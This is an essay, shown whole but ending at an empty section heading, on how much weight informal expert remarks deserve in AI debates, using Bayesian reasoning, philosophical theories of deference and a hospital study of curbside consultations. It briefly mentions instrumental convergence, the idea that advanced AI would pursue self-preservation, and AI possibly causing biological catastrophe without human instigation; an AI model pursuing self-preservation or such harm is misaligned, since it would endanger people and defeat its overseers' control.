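# Informal Expert Testimony as Evidence in Cross-Disciplinary AI Debates

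## Three kinds of informal expert testimony and why AI debates rely on them

Informal expert testimony is an expert's opinion that reaches other people without any procedure to record the question, the reasons or the expert's confidence. Examples include a remark over coffee, an answer on a podcast and a line in a newspaper profile. Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it heavily. People who disagree about whether AI will speed up chemistry, eliminate office jobs or help someone start an epidemic eventually cite a chemist, an economist or a Nobel laureate. How much such a remark should change a listener's mind is a question for social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how "we rationally rely on others" when we want to know something (Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*).

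Formal alternatives exist. More than 100 experts from several disciplines contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a synthesis of evidence, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Its conclusions are public. But few people with a narrow question and a deadline can convene a panel, so they ask whoever is nearby.

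In a hypothetical case, a forecaster wants to estimate whether AI-run laboratories will find, by 2035, a catalyst that makes ammonia for fertiliser cheaply at room temperature. She asks a chemist in a coffee queue at a conference, and he says, "I doubt it. People have been after that for decades." A week later, a colleague of hers mentions in a meeting that the forecaster checked with chemists and they don't think it will happen. An official at the meeting, who is drafting advice on research funding, then writes down that chemists say it is impossible.

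The exchange in the coffee queue was a hallway consultation, a quick, usually unrecorded question to an expert who has not studied the case. The name comes from medicine. *Curbside Consultations* (2010), a column for psychiatrists by the insurance manager PRMS, lists "hallway" among the nicknames for informal consultations, in which a doctor describes a patient to a colleague who neither sees the patient nor reads the chart. PRMS considers these consultations a desirable part of medical practice but warns doctors against basing a diagnosis on one.

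The colleague in the meeting passed on a secondhand dismissal, which is a report that experts reject a claim, made by someone other than those experts. The official never met the chemist and could not have named him.

The case also involves single-field authority, which is standing earned in one field and used to support a judgment that requires other fields as well. The chemist may know a great deal about catalysts, but whether the forecast comes true also depends on how many candidate materials an automated laboratory can test in a year and on the price of the natural gas that conventional ammonia plants use. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) opens its general argument against judging outside one's field with a well-known real example, Linus Pauling. Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against atomic weapons, then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could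 treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects.

These labels overlap. A single remark can start as a hallway consultation, persuade people because of the speaker's single-field authority, and end up as a secondhand dismissal, as the chemist's did.

### Fields, experts and hybrid questions

Telling when an expert has stepped outside a field requires knowing where the field ends. Ballantyne defines a field by a set of questions, which can be far narrower than a university department. An expert in the field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to evaluate that evidence well. The definition does not require experts to be right, so Newton was an expert on the physics of his day even though later physicists rejected many of his views.

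The definition is stricter than it looks, because the job title "chemist" covers thousands of fields in this sense. The man in the coffee queue may have spent twenty years on polymers, in which case he would know the vocabulary of ammonia catalysts but otherwise be a layman. Ballantyne observes that people who call someone an expert on a whole discipline are normally describing that person's social standing. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, draws a similar line between experts by status, whom the public treats as authorities, and experts by reliability, who have a record of being right. Reliability is a much better guide to good answers, but outsiders can seldom check it, while status is easy to see. People who hear informal testimony nearly always learn the speaker's status but not their record.

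A hybrid question (Ballantyne writes "hybridized") is one that requires evidence, skills or both from two or more fields to answer. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, because palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers each have part of the evidence.

Most disputed questions about AI are hybrid. A claim about how AI will affect medicine, war or wages combines a claim about what AI systems will be able to do with a claim about the thing affected, and different people study the two. Only narrow questions, such as whether a particular model can pass a particular test, are exceptions. Someone would have to know a great deal to judge whether AI could cause a catastrophe through biology, a question that governments now take seriously.

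| Part of the question | Fields that study it |
|---|---|
| What current and future models can do with biological problems | Machine learning, model evaluation |
| Whether their help brings a dangerous pathogen within someone's reach | Virology, synthetic biology |
| How far a lack of hands-on laboratory skill would still stop people | Laboratory practice, history of weapons programmes |
| Who would want to try, and with what resources | Terrorism research, arms control |
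| How far an outbreak would spread | Epidemiology, public health |
| Whether screening, vaccines and law would hold it back | Biosecurity policy, medicine, law |
| Whether an AI system might pursue such harm without a human instigator | AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals) |

Institutions that formally study the subject organise their work across disciplines. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) came from a committee that worked under three parent bodies, one each for life sciences, computer science, and international security and arms control.

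Experts in the same row of the table also disagree. One long-standing reason to worry less about AI and biological weapons is that making one takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up at the bench and can't easily write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments put too much trust in this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive, though a chemistry case bears on biology only by analogy. According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Bengio and colleagues remain substantially uncertain how much AI raises the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing such weapons.

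Suppose a virologist, with one particular step in mind, tells a reporter that no amateur could ever carry out a biological attack. The remark could matter more than its single row in the table suggests, because a deliberate attack by an amateur needs every step to succeed. A firm and well-founded "no" about one necessary step would rule out that scenario, whatever the other experts think, while a "yes" about one step would not establish it. But the claim in dispute is usually that AI changes the very step the virologist has in mind, by coaching the amateur through it. Judging that takes knowledge of amateurs, of laboratories and of what the models can now do, so the step is a hybrid question too.

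AI expertise also spans several fields. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year of professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. This idea is basic to many arguments about catastrophe. By contrast, every respondent had more than heard of machine learning algorithms. The safety researchers in the sample knew somewhat less than the other respondents about technical machine learning topics. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the respondents, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the gap is large enough to matter.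 Someone can build excellent models without being an expert, in Ballantyne's sense, on whether such models might one day resist control.

### Why nobody can do without testimony

Ignoring what experts say in passing and looking only at the evidence can't work as a general policy, as Hardwig (1985) explained in *Epistemic Dependence*. Suppose person A has done the research and has good evidence for a claim. Person B hasn't, and perhaps couldn't follow the research, but has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for the claim. Hardwig argues that B's belief is rational. Everyone believes far more than they could personally verify, so if B's belief is irrational, then so are most beliefs in any complex society, and people become less rational the more their society finds out. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested opinions, so Hardwig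 concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself."

Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that reported measurements of short-lived "charmed" particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50, and one group of 40 people spent about 60 more analysing a third of the results. Hardwig points out that many co-authors on such a paper would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. All 99 were experimentalists, and none could have made any revisions to theory that the results might require. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, extends the point to government. He argues that public decision-makers can't avoid depending on expert testimony, and that the expert disciplines depend on it too, above all when a claim crosses from one field to another.

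Hardwig's argument justifies less reliance on experts than people who quote them may suppose. He requires that a chain of trust end in somebody who has the evidence, and he counts as experts only people who have studied the matter in a sustained and systematic way. In the ammonia story, the chain runs from the official through the colleague and the forecaster to the chemist. If the chemist works on catalysts, the chain ends in evidence about catalysts and never reaches anyone with evidence about automated laboratories.

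The physicists had the further advantage of meeting and arguing until they knew what their separate findings implied together. Hardwig describes how a group can know something that no member has checked alone. One person establishes *n*, another establishes *o*, and a third, who trusts them both, knows that *p* follows if *n* and *o* are true. The group needs someone who knows that last step. In a public argument about AI and biology, an article may quote a virologist and a computer scientist side by side, though nobody has worked out what follows from the two quotations together.

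AI debates rely on informal testimony partly because many of the disputed systems don't exist yet, so no one can test them. Where tests are possible, the results tend to lag behind the technology, a problem that One Giant Leap's blog post on the 2026 safety report, *The AI evidence dilemma*, names in its title. Officials can act on incomplete evidence or wait while the systems change, and in the meantime an expert's opinion is often the most up-to-date evidence available. Much of the argument also takes place where experts talk freely. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the optimistic and pessimistic positions on extinction, jobs and human relationships entirely from what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme. In those interviews, the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over morals. An earlier project brought opposing experts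 together for months of structured discussion, and their views barely converged, though their disagreements were of the same kind.

Readers must decide how much weight to give such testimony. To defer to an expert is to adopt their judgment, fully or partly, because it is theirs. Some philosophers hold that laypeople should set aside their own assessment and defer completely, since the expert's will usually be better. Worsnip reports the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's objection that complete deference would oblige people to accept an expert's statement even when it is obviously absurd. He thinks this objection is stronger against deferring to one expert than against deferring to a broad consensus. Informal testimony usually comes from one expert, so partial deference is the reasonable default.

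Philosophers disagree about whether testimony is evidence for the claim it reports. Hardwig held that a listener's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim, because the case for the claim is no stronger after the listener learns that the expert has evidence than it was before. Worsnip notes that more recent philosophers find this notion of evidence too narrow, since a reliable person's statement that something is true is evidence that it is true. Their view suits AI debates better because it lets a listener treat testimony as strong or weak evidence and weigh it against other things they know.

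### Reasons and verdicts

Experts can share their reasons as well as their conclusions. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a range of ways a novice might encounter expert views, from a bare statement or a shortened account in the popular press to a full debate between two experts. Hearing the reasons lets a listener examine them instead of only trusting or distrusting the conclusion.

How much they can do depends on the reason. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't find out whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. If the chemist had told the forecaster that a certain reaction step binds nitrogen too tightly, his reason would have been esoteric. She couldn't have judged it herself, though she could have taken it to a second chemist. The reason he did give, that people have been after this for decades, is exoteric because she can look up the history. She can also notice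 that it is about the pace of human chemists, while her question was about machines that might work much faster. She couldn't have noticed that if he had only said "I doubt it."

Hearing an expert's reasons also helps a listener judge the expert. Hardwig was right that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but Goldman replies that the novice may still have grounds for thinking that the expert has good reasons. One way to get such grounds is to watch how the expert answers objections, which a listener can't do when given only a verdict.

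Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, uses the term "black-box expertise" for expert opinion that outsiders couldn't investigate even if they wanted to. One of his examples is the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy, which dozens of news outlets repeated. McKinsey cited a proprietary database and the experience of more than 100 unnamed experts, so although the estimate appeared in a written report, it gave readers no more to check than a casual remark would. Another example is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's remark that there was perhaps a 50/50 chance of catastrophe soon after AI systems reach human level. Boyd complains that the basis for the number is completely opaque. That is fair about the quotation but less fair to Christiano, who had written at length elsewhere about how such a catastrophe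 might come about, though that explanation mostly didn't spread with the number.

Stated reasons have their own weaknesses. *Why They Disagree* warns that the reasoning people express may not match the private reasoning that produced their opinion, and a podcast guest has an incentive to pick the argument that is easiest to follow. Experts also know things they can't put into words. A chemist with thirty years of lab experience may be right that a reaction won't work but be unable to explain why to a forecaster, or even to another chemist. If the chemist has watched that kind of reaction fail many times, their unexplained verdict can deserve more trust than a fluent argument from someone who has never run one.

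## How far one expert's word should change a belief

The chemist in the coffee queue gave the forecaster a verdict and an incomplete reason for it. She still has to decide how much his remark should change her own probability estimate. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which works for any kind of evidence, whether a thermometer reading or a chemist's opinion.

In an invented example with the same two people, the forecaster gives the ammonia claim a probability of 40% before she asks anyone. This time the chemist doesn't just doubt the claim but calls it impossible. To use his answer, she has to estimate how often he would call a claim like this impossible if it were false, and how often he would do so if it were true. She guesses 80% if it were false and 30% if it were true.

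Among 100 claims like this one, 40 would be true and 60 false. The chemist would dismiss 12 of the true claims and 48 of the false ones. Since 12 of the 60 claims he dismisses would be true, she should give this claim a 20% chance of being true after he dismisses it.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one multiplication if she works in odds:

odds after the testimony = odds before it × likelihood ratio

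Her starting odds are 40 to 60, or 2/3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the testimony if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 30/80, or 3/8. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%.

The chemist's word has cut her estimate in half, but people who started with different estimates should end with different ones. A colleague who began at 80% should end at 60%, and one who began at 10% should end at 4%. Both have given the chemist the same weight and still disagree by more than fifty percentage points, so a listener who stays optimistic after an expert's dismissal hasn't necessarily ignored it.

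### Why the weight lies in the ratio

How far a chemist's dismissal should lower a belief depends just as much on how often he rejects good ideas as on how often he rejects bad ones. People who quote a dismissal tend to think only of the second rate, the 80%, which makes it sound like strong evidence that the idea is bad. The table keeps the forecaster's starting point of 40% and varies the chemist's rejection rates. All the rates are invented.

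| Chemist | Says "impossible" if the claim is false | Says "impossible" if it is true | Likelihood ratio | Her belief if he says it | Her belief if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 30% | 0.38 | 20% | 70% |
| Seldom rejects a true claim | 80% | 10% | 0.13 | 8% | 75% |
| Often rejects a true claim | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 33% | 57% |
| Seldom calls anything impossible | 8% | 3% | 0.38 | 20% | 41% |
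| Dismisses everything unfamiliar | 95% | 95% | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Very hard to impress | 99% | 90% | 0.91 | 38% | 87% |

When the chemist who seldom calls anything impossible does say it, her belief should change exactly as much as when the baseline chemist says it, because 8 to 3 is the same ratio as 80 to 30. The chemist who dismisses everything unfamiliar leaves her at 40%, however eminent or emphatic he is, because she could have predicted his answer without knowing anything about ammonia. A "no" from the very hard-to-impress chemist should barely change her belief, but if he hears the claim and declines to reject it, she should raise her estimate to 87%.

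The rates depend on both the person and the type of claim. A chemist may be very good at spotting the flaw in another chemist's proposal, because he can compare it with hundreds he has seen. But a claim about what AI-run laboratories will do by 2035 looks strange to him whether it is true or false, and for that sort of claim he may be in the fifth row of the table. We can't tell from his record with ordinary proposals which row he is in.

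The forecaster has to guess both rates, because nobody has 100 ammonia claims to count. If she thinks the chemist might reject anywhere from 10% to 60% of true claims, her answer could be anywhere from 8% to 33%. That range doesn't allow for a badly worded question or a remark that someone shortened before it reached her. She can't easily avoid guessing, though. A listener who drops straight to 2% is in effect assuming that the chemist almost never rejects a true claim, which she might not believe if she had to write it down.

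### When the expert states a probability

Some experts give a probability instead of saying "impossible". Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, considers a weather app that reports, to a user's complete surprise, a 30% chance of a hurricane in London on Thursday. He raises four objections to handling such a report with Bayes' rule alone. The user would need to have rates ready for every expert, topic and possible answer, which is more than any real person could manage. She has probably never considered a London hurricane, so she has no starting probability to revise. If she does have one, it is an ignorant guess that shouldn't count for much. And the method doesn't guarantee that she will end up near 30%, where her belief ought to be.

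These complaints are strong when Bayes' rule is applied to a weather service, since people can check thousands of its forecasts. They are weaker when it is applied to a man in a coffee queue, because the listener mainly has to work out how much to doubt him.

The obvious alternative is to match the expert. Philosophers call this principle Reflection, and for a single claim it looks like this:

P(claim | the expert gives it probability *x*) = *x*

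Matching an expert's probability makes most sense when she is calibrated, meaning that things she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for her other numbers. Roussos defends matching for uncalibrated experts too, as an idealisation. He argues that we know their numbers are off but usually not in which direction, and that we should still expect to do better with their numbers than with our own.

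The ammonia forecaster does know the direction. She estimates that a fifth of the claims her chemist calls impossible come true, so his "impossible" means 20%. If she took him literally and set her probability to zero, even a working catalyst couldn't change her mind, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

Reflection has a deeper fault, which appears when experts are unsure of their own reliability. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts "modest". In a simplified example, a listener decides to defer to whoever is best informed in the room. Suppose that person is Ana, but Ana is only 70% sure that she is the best informed. Under Reflection, the listener should adopt all of Ana's opinions on the assumption that Ana is the best informed, including her 70% confidence that she is. But on that same assumption, the listener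 has to be 100% sure that Ana is the best informed. No consistent set of probabilities can meet both requirements. A listener who holds to Reflection can therefore defer only to people she is certain have no such doubts, which would rule out most of the experts worth asking.

The usual repair, New Reflection, has the listener adopt the opinions that the expert would hold if she learned that she was the expert. This removes the contradiction, but some terrible advisers still qualify as experts. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert who faces two possibilities and always gives 80% to the wrong one. If she learned that she was the expert, she could work out which possibility was real, so a listener who is split 50–50 can satisfy New Reflection while treating her as the expert. Yet he knows that her actual opinion always favors the wrong possibility, and he would lose every even-odds bet he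 let her place for him.

Their own proposal starts from the bets. To defer to someone, in their account, is to prefer giving that person power of attorney: for any decision, you would rather have it made with their probabilities than with yours. Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. Write E(*X*) for the expert's estimate of some quantity *X*, and L for the listener's estimate. Then for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*:

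L(*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

If you totally trust an expert and learn that their estimate of a quantity is at least *t*, yours should be at least *t* too. The corresponding rule for "at most" follows from this one. For a yes-or-no claim, the quantity is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the estimate is a probability. A forecaster who totally trusts the chemist, and who learns that he puts the probability of the ammonia claim at 10% or less, should therefore put it at 10% or less too. Unlike Reflection, the principle can apply to experts who doubt themselves.

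A listener can trust an expert without adopting her probability. *Deference Done Better* constructs a case with four equally likely situations. In one, the claim is true and the expert is certain of it. In another, it is false and she is certain of that. In the remaining two she says 60%, but the claim is true in only one of them, so a listener who hears "60%" should hold 50%. He should still let her bet for him. At 50%, he would turn down a ticket that costs 55 cents and pays a dollar if the claim is true, so he would make nothing. She would buy it in three of the four situations and win in two, getting back $2.00 after spending $1.65. Her 60% is a little too high, but being certain and right in the other two situations more than makes up for it.

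The principle uses the word "quantity" because trusting an expert on each separate claim doesn't always add up to trusting her on a choice that depends on several of them at once. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which a listener trusts the expert on every yes-or-no question, including how likely one thing is if another is true, and should still make a decision himself rather than leave it to her. He gives three outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and a gamble on them pays 29, −3 and −13 respectively. The expert will accept the gamble whatever she thinks, but by his own probabilities it loses 0.26 on average.

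Trust in an expert can be limited to a topic. People use the weather forecaster's numbers to plan a picnic but ignore her views on whether food has spoiled. For the ammonia forecaster, the power-of-attorney test is more useful than the formula. She would probably let the chemist choose which of two catalysts to spend her money on. It is less clear whether she would let him decide how much to spend on automated laboratories, and her question about 2035 depends on both kinds of judgment.

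### Knowing more and reasoning better

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons to defer to an expert. A "database expert" deserves deference because she has more information, and an "analyst expert" because she is better at judging how one fact bears on another. Most real experts are some of each. A chemist, for example, may have read about hundreds of failed catalysts and also be able to judge how much a new result matters.

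The distinction matters when the listener knows something the expert doesn't. This happens often in AI debates, because the person asking may follow the technology more closely than the person answering. Suppose, in the same invented example, the forecaster has heard of an unpublished result in which an automated laboratory made ammonia at close to room temperature with a new family of materials, though at a hopelessly high price. The chemist hasn't heard of it and puts the 2035 claim at 5%, and she has to decide whether to adopt his estimate.

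She should not, and this follows even if she trusts him completely. Say that, before she heard of the result, she would have matched every one of his probabilities. Learning the result means dividing her probability that the claim and the result are both true by her probability that the result is true. Those were his probabilities, so she is dividing his numbers:

L(claim | result) = E(claim and result) / E(result) = E(claim | result)

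If the expert would have given 10% to such a result and 3% to the result and the claim together, the listener should now give the claim a probability of 30% (3/10). That is the expert's probability for the claim conditional on the result, which she knows and he doesn't. Matching his 5% would ignore the result, and so would averaging it with her earlier 40% to get 22.5%.

Adam Elga calls an adviser a guru if you adopt their opinion after updating it on whatever you know that they don't. The New Reflection principle makes the same adjustment for one particular fact, that the expert is the expert.

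If the chemist already knew about the result, his 5% includes it, and she would be counting it twice. She may also misjudge what he would make of it. A result that looks like a breakthrough to her may look to him like contamination, or like another of the many promising results that came to nothing. She can avoid both problems by telling him about it and asking again, which takes a minute if he is still in the queue. If he has gone, she has to estimate his reaction, and she should be less sure of the 30% than the simple division suggests.

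### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers who favour complete deference think the listener usually shouldn't weigh her own evidence. Linda Zagzebski, who adapted Joseph Raz's theory of political authority to belief, holds that an authority's testimony is a "preemptive" reason, which replaces the listener's other reasons on the question instead of being weighed with them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains the idea with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops because the light is red. She still knows that she is late and that fines are expensive, but neither is part of her reason for stopping.

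The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose the chemist is right about chemistry more often than the forecaster, and the forecaster forms her own view first and then leans towards his. She makes mistakes at his rate when this brings her to his answer, but at her own higher rate when she still disagrees. Raz concludes that she can match his record only by letting his judgment replace hers.

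Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. Rats learn to guess green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to predict the red flashes too, without any way of telling when one is coming, so they guess green on about three-quarters of the trials and are right only 62.5% of the time.

One of Lackey's replies is that a listener could weigh her own reasons and still follow the expert every time, because his testimony always outweighs them. Her record would be as good as if she had set those reasons aside. Another is that some policies do better than always following him, such as following him except when the listener knows he is wrong.

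The second reply is true but easy to overrate, because a person can feel sure that an expert is wrong and be mistaken. If the chemist is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, he is wrong on ten. A forecaster who overrules him on 20 of them can at best correct those ten and add ten errors of her own, so she does no better than if she had copied him. Overruling him improves her accuracy only if he is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. That can happen if she overrules him rarely and for good reasons, such as the unpublished result, but it is unlikely if she just rejects the answers she dislikes.

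Worsnip describes a more modest case for setting one's own view aside. A perfect reasoner might give the expert's word nearly all the weight and her own assessment a little, but real people overrate their own judgment and may do better with a blunt rule of deferring to the expert. He finds this most convincing where the listener is incompetent to assess the evidence, such as someone untrained who works through raw climate data to decide whether humans are warming the planet. That person makes a procedural mistake even if he gets the right answer.

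One objection to complete deference is that it means blind trust, even in absurd statements. In the standard example, a trusted physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. If her word has replaced all his other reasons, he seems to have no reason left to refuse. Zagzebski answers that he can withdraw his judgment that she is an authority. Lackey thinks this reply gives up complete deference, because the patient has to weigh the advice against what he already knows about pills to notice that it is absurd. She adds that some people never withdraw the judgment. Cult members, for example, can sincerely conclude, by the standards the cult has taught them, that the leader is a better guide than they are. In a later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, she raises a further objection about experts who prey on the people who trust them.

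In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption but drops Zagzebski's answer. If an authority's word deprives a reason of all its weight, that reason can't then defeat the authority. Suppose someone reliable tells you that red lamps are shining on some widgets. Looking again at how red the widgets are doesn't help, because you need a separate reason to doubt the informant. So, he argues, a layperson can reject an expert's claim on grounds outside the expert's field, or because most other experts disagree, but never merely because it sounds outrageous.

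A claim can sound absurd and still be true. If a rope wrapped tightly around the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, most people would expect almost no gap between the rope and the ground, but the gap would be 1.9 metres all the way round. A listener who rejected every claim that sounded absurd would wrongly reject this one and a fair amount of physics.

Grundmann's positive argument starts with a school pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her daily experience suggests he was wrong, but Einstein had the same kind of experience and took it into account. If she adds hers to his verdict, she counts it twice and moves away from a judgment she herself considers better. Grundmann concludes that she should give her own experience no additional weight.

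Grundmann says the argument depends on three conditions. The listener must have no reason to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on matters outside his field, or that equally rational people could read the evidence differently. He expects all three to hold in ordinary encounters between laypeople and experts, and they do hold for Sara and Einstein.

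It is hard to find a condition for full replacement that holds for the forecaster and the chemist. The forecaster knows about the unpublished result, and the chemist's "impossible" rests partly on a guess about what AI systems will be able to do. Reasonable people read the evidence about the next decade of AI very differently. Grundmann also accepts that an expert's word only partly displaces the listener's own reasons when the evidence of expertise is weak, for instance second- or third-hand. So the most careful defence of full replacement doesn't cover most informal testimony in AI debates.

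Lackey's alternative is to treat every expert as an adviser. Jurors do this when each side calls its own expert witness. They listen to both and decide the verdict themselves. An adviser should also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results tells him he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so. She may well know that the diagnosis is correct, but she can't explain or defend it, and Lackey thinks that makes her assertion improper. This standard seems too strict for a veteran chemist who is right about a reaction and can't say why, but it is fair for a person who repeats an expert opinion and knows nothing else about the matter.

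### Deferring in part

If weighing is the right approach, the forecaster needs some way to do it when the chemist gives a number. The simplest is an average. Let *w* be how probable she thinks it is that he is better placed than she is on this particular question:

new probability = *w* × his probability + (1 − *w*) × her own

Suppose an expert gives a claim a 5% probability, a listener gives it 40%, and she is 70% sure that he is better placed to judge. Then she should move to 15.5%. If she were 95% sure, she would move to just under 7%, which is close to copying him. If she were certain, she would copy him, so preemption is the limiting case. The two camps therefore disagree less about an ordinary visit to the doctor than they seem to, since most patients should be nearly certain that the doctor knows better.

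The listener has to set *w* after hearing the expert's claim, because what he says is also evidence about how reliable he is. The patient told to take 4,000 pills may have been 99% sure that his physician knew more about medicine than he did, but he was even surer that nobody should swallow more than a pill a second. A slip of the tongue, a joke or a misprint explains the advice far better than any medical discovery does. He therefore stops trusting that advice, though his trust in the physician may recover when she corrects herself.

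Averaging has a limit that Hall's distinction helps to explain. An average can never fall outside the two numbers that go into it. That is fine when both people have looked at the same evidence and one of them reads it better. It is wrong when they hold different evidence. Suppose the forecaster and the chemist both began at 50%, studied entirely separate evidence and each reached 70%. The average is 70%, but each has independent grounds for the claim, and multiplying the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, gives about 84%. With a database expert, then, the listener does better to go back to likelihood ratios. (How much a second and third expert add is a harder question, because experts seldom have entirely separate evidence.)

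Whichever method she uses, the forecaster should record her independent impression, the 40% she reached before allowing for anyone else's opinion, separately from the adjusted figure. Lackey points out that someone who has let an authority replace all her own reasons has little basis left for a belief if the authority turns out not to deserve that trust. Suppose the forecaster learns a month later that the chemist has spent his career on polymers, and she raises her estimate of how often he would call a true claim about ammonia catalysts impossible from 30% to 60%. If she kept the 40%, she can redo the calculation and move from 20% to 33%, but if she recorded only that a chemist called the claim impossible, she has to start again.

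## Hallway consultations: what a quick question leaves out

All of these calculations assume that the chemist answered the question the forecaster had in mind, but in a coffee queue he may not have. She picks what to tell him, he guesses the rest, and if he guesses wrong, neither of them finds out. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens to forecasters, but doctors at one American hospital have counted how often it happens to doctors there.

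### The Denver Health study

*Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013) describes a year-long study at Denver Health, a 500-bed public hospital. Marisha Burden, the lead author, and her colleagues were hospitalists, doctors who specialise in the care of hospital patients. Doctors from other departments, most often psychiatry, asked them quick questions about a patient without asking them to see the patient.

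The hospitalist who took the question could ask anything in return but could not open the patient's record, and gave advice as usual. If the asker agreed, a second hospitalist was told only who the patient was and what the question had been. Within a few hours, this doctor examined the patient, took a full history and read the record. Afterwards the two hospitalists decided together whether the first had received the right facts and whether the full consultation had changed the patient's care.

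The hospitalists took 50 questions on 215 study days, and in three cases the asking department declined the second visit. In the other 47, the information was wrong in 13 and incomplete in 16. It was both in five, so 24 patients had wrong or incomplete information.

| | Good information (23 patients) | Bad information (24 patients) | All 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doctor's advice differed from the first's | 7 | 19 | 26 |
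| Full consultation changed the patient's care | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| The change was a major one | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Doctors thought the quick consultation was not enough | 2 | 16 | 18 |

The second doctor sometimes found a problem nobody had asked about, so care changed slightly more often than advice differed. In one case the asker wanted to know when to repeat a chest X-ray, but the patient turned out to have sepsis from a drug-resistant organism and needed a different antibiotic.

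Even when the first doctor had good information (the left-hand column), the second gave different advice to 7 of 23 patients, so some of the disagreement comes simply from having two doctors look at the same case. The gap between the columns may also be somewhat exaggerated. The same two doctors judged both the information and the change in care, with both sets of notes in front of them, and they may have searched harder for a missing fact where the advice had changed. A third doctor, with more than 35 years of experience, reviewed the cases and mostly agreed about which patients' care had changed, but did not separately judge whether the information was bad.

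Burden and colleagues looked for warning signs of bad information and found none. Both senior and junior doctors passed it on. The asker's department and the medical topic made no detectable difference, nor did the number of questions the hospitalist asked in return, though hospitalists asked at least three in more than 80% of cases. With 47 patients and only nine fully qualified senior askers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

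They also report that the hospitalists' feeling that a case needed a formal consultation did not predict bad information. That is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, where 16 of the 18 consultations that seemed inadequate rested on bad information. Perhaps the table records what the two doctors concluded afterwards and the text refers to what the first doctor felt at the time, in which case the problem was obvious only in hindsight.

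The study covers one hospital, where the patients may have been more complicated than average and the trainees less practised at summarising their cases. The doctors knew they were taking part in research, which may have changed how they behaved. Burden and colleagues ran it as a quality improvement project and state that the results are not generalizable.

### What the asker doesn't know to mention

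In *Consulting curbside?* (2013), an interview in Today's Hospitalist, Burden described a man with a count of over a million platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. This was far above normal. He had no symptoms, and the hospitalists heard nothing in his history that would explain the count, so they began to suspect a disease of the blood itself. When they examined him, they learned that his platelets were high because his body was reacting to a recent stab wound and a lung infection.

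The first line of thought was reasonable given what the hospitalists had heard. Burden says that askers may not know which facts the consultant needs, or may know the case well and forget to mention one. The second explanation applies to anyone who has worked on a question for months.

Asking a better question helps up to a point. In *Does the structure of clinical questions affect the outcome of curbside consultations*, Bergus, Randall and colleagues (2000) analysed 708 questions that family doctors in Iowa had e-mailed to specialists. Specialists were more likely to answer, and less likely to ask for a formal consultation, when the question named the treatment or test under consideration and the result the doctor hoped for. Only 38% of the questions named both. But Bergus and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct, and a clear question can still leave out a fact as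 important as the stab wound. In *A web-based telemedicine system for low-resource settings 13 years on*, specialists who advised distant colleagues called the question clear in 92% of their replies, but called the information that came with it inadequate in 30%.

Doctors who ask quick questions are also less likely than those who answer them to think information is missing. Kuo, Gifford and Stein (1998), in *Curbside Consultation Practices and Attitudes Among Primary Care Physicians and Medical Subspecialists*, surveyed 413 doctors in Rhode Island. About 80% of the specialists thought the information in these conversations was insufficient, but only about 50% of the primary care doctors, who usually do the asking, agreed. Gwiazdon and Stead (2026), in *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice*, found a similar gap at a teaching hospital. General doctors said they reviewed the relevant material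 before asking a quick question, but infectious disease specialists thought they did so less reliably. Fewer than a quarter of the doctors contacted replied, so this finding is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the earlier survey.

### Gaps in a question about AI

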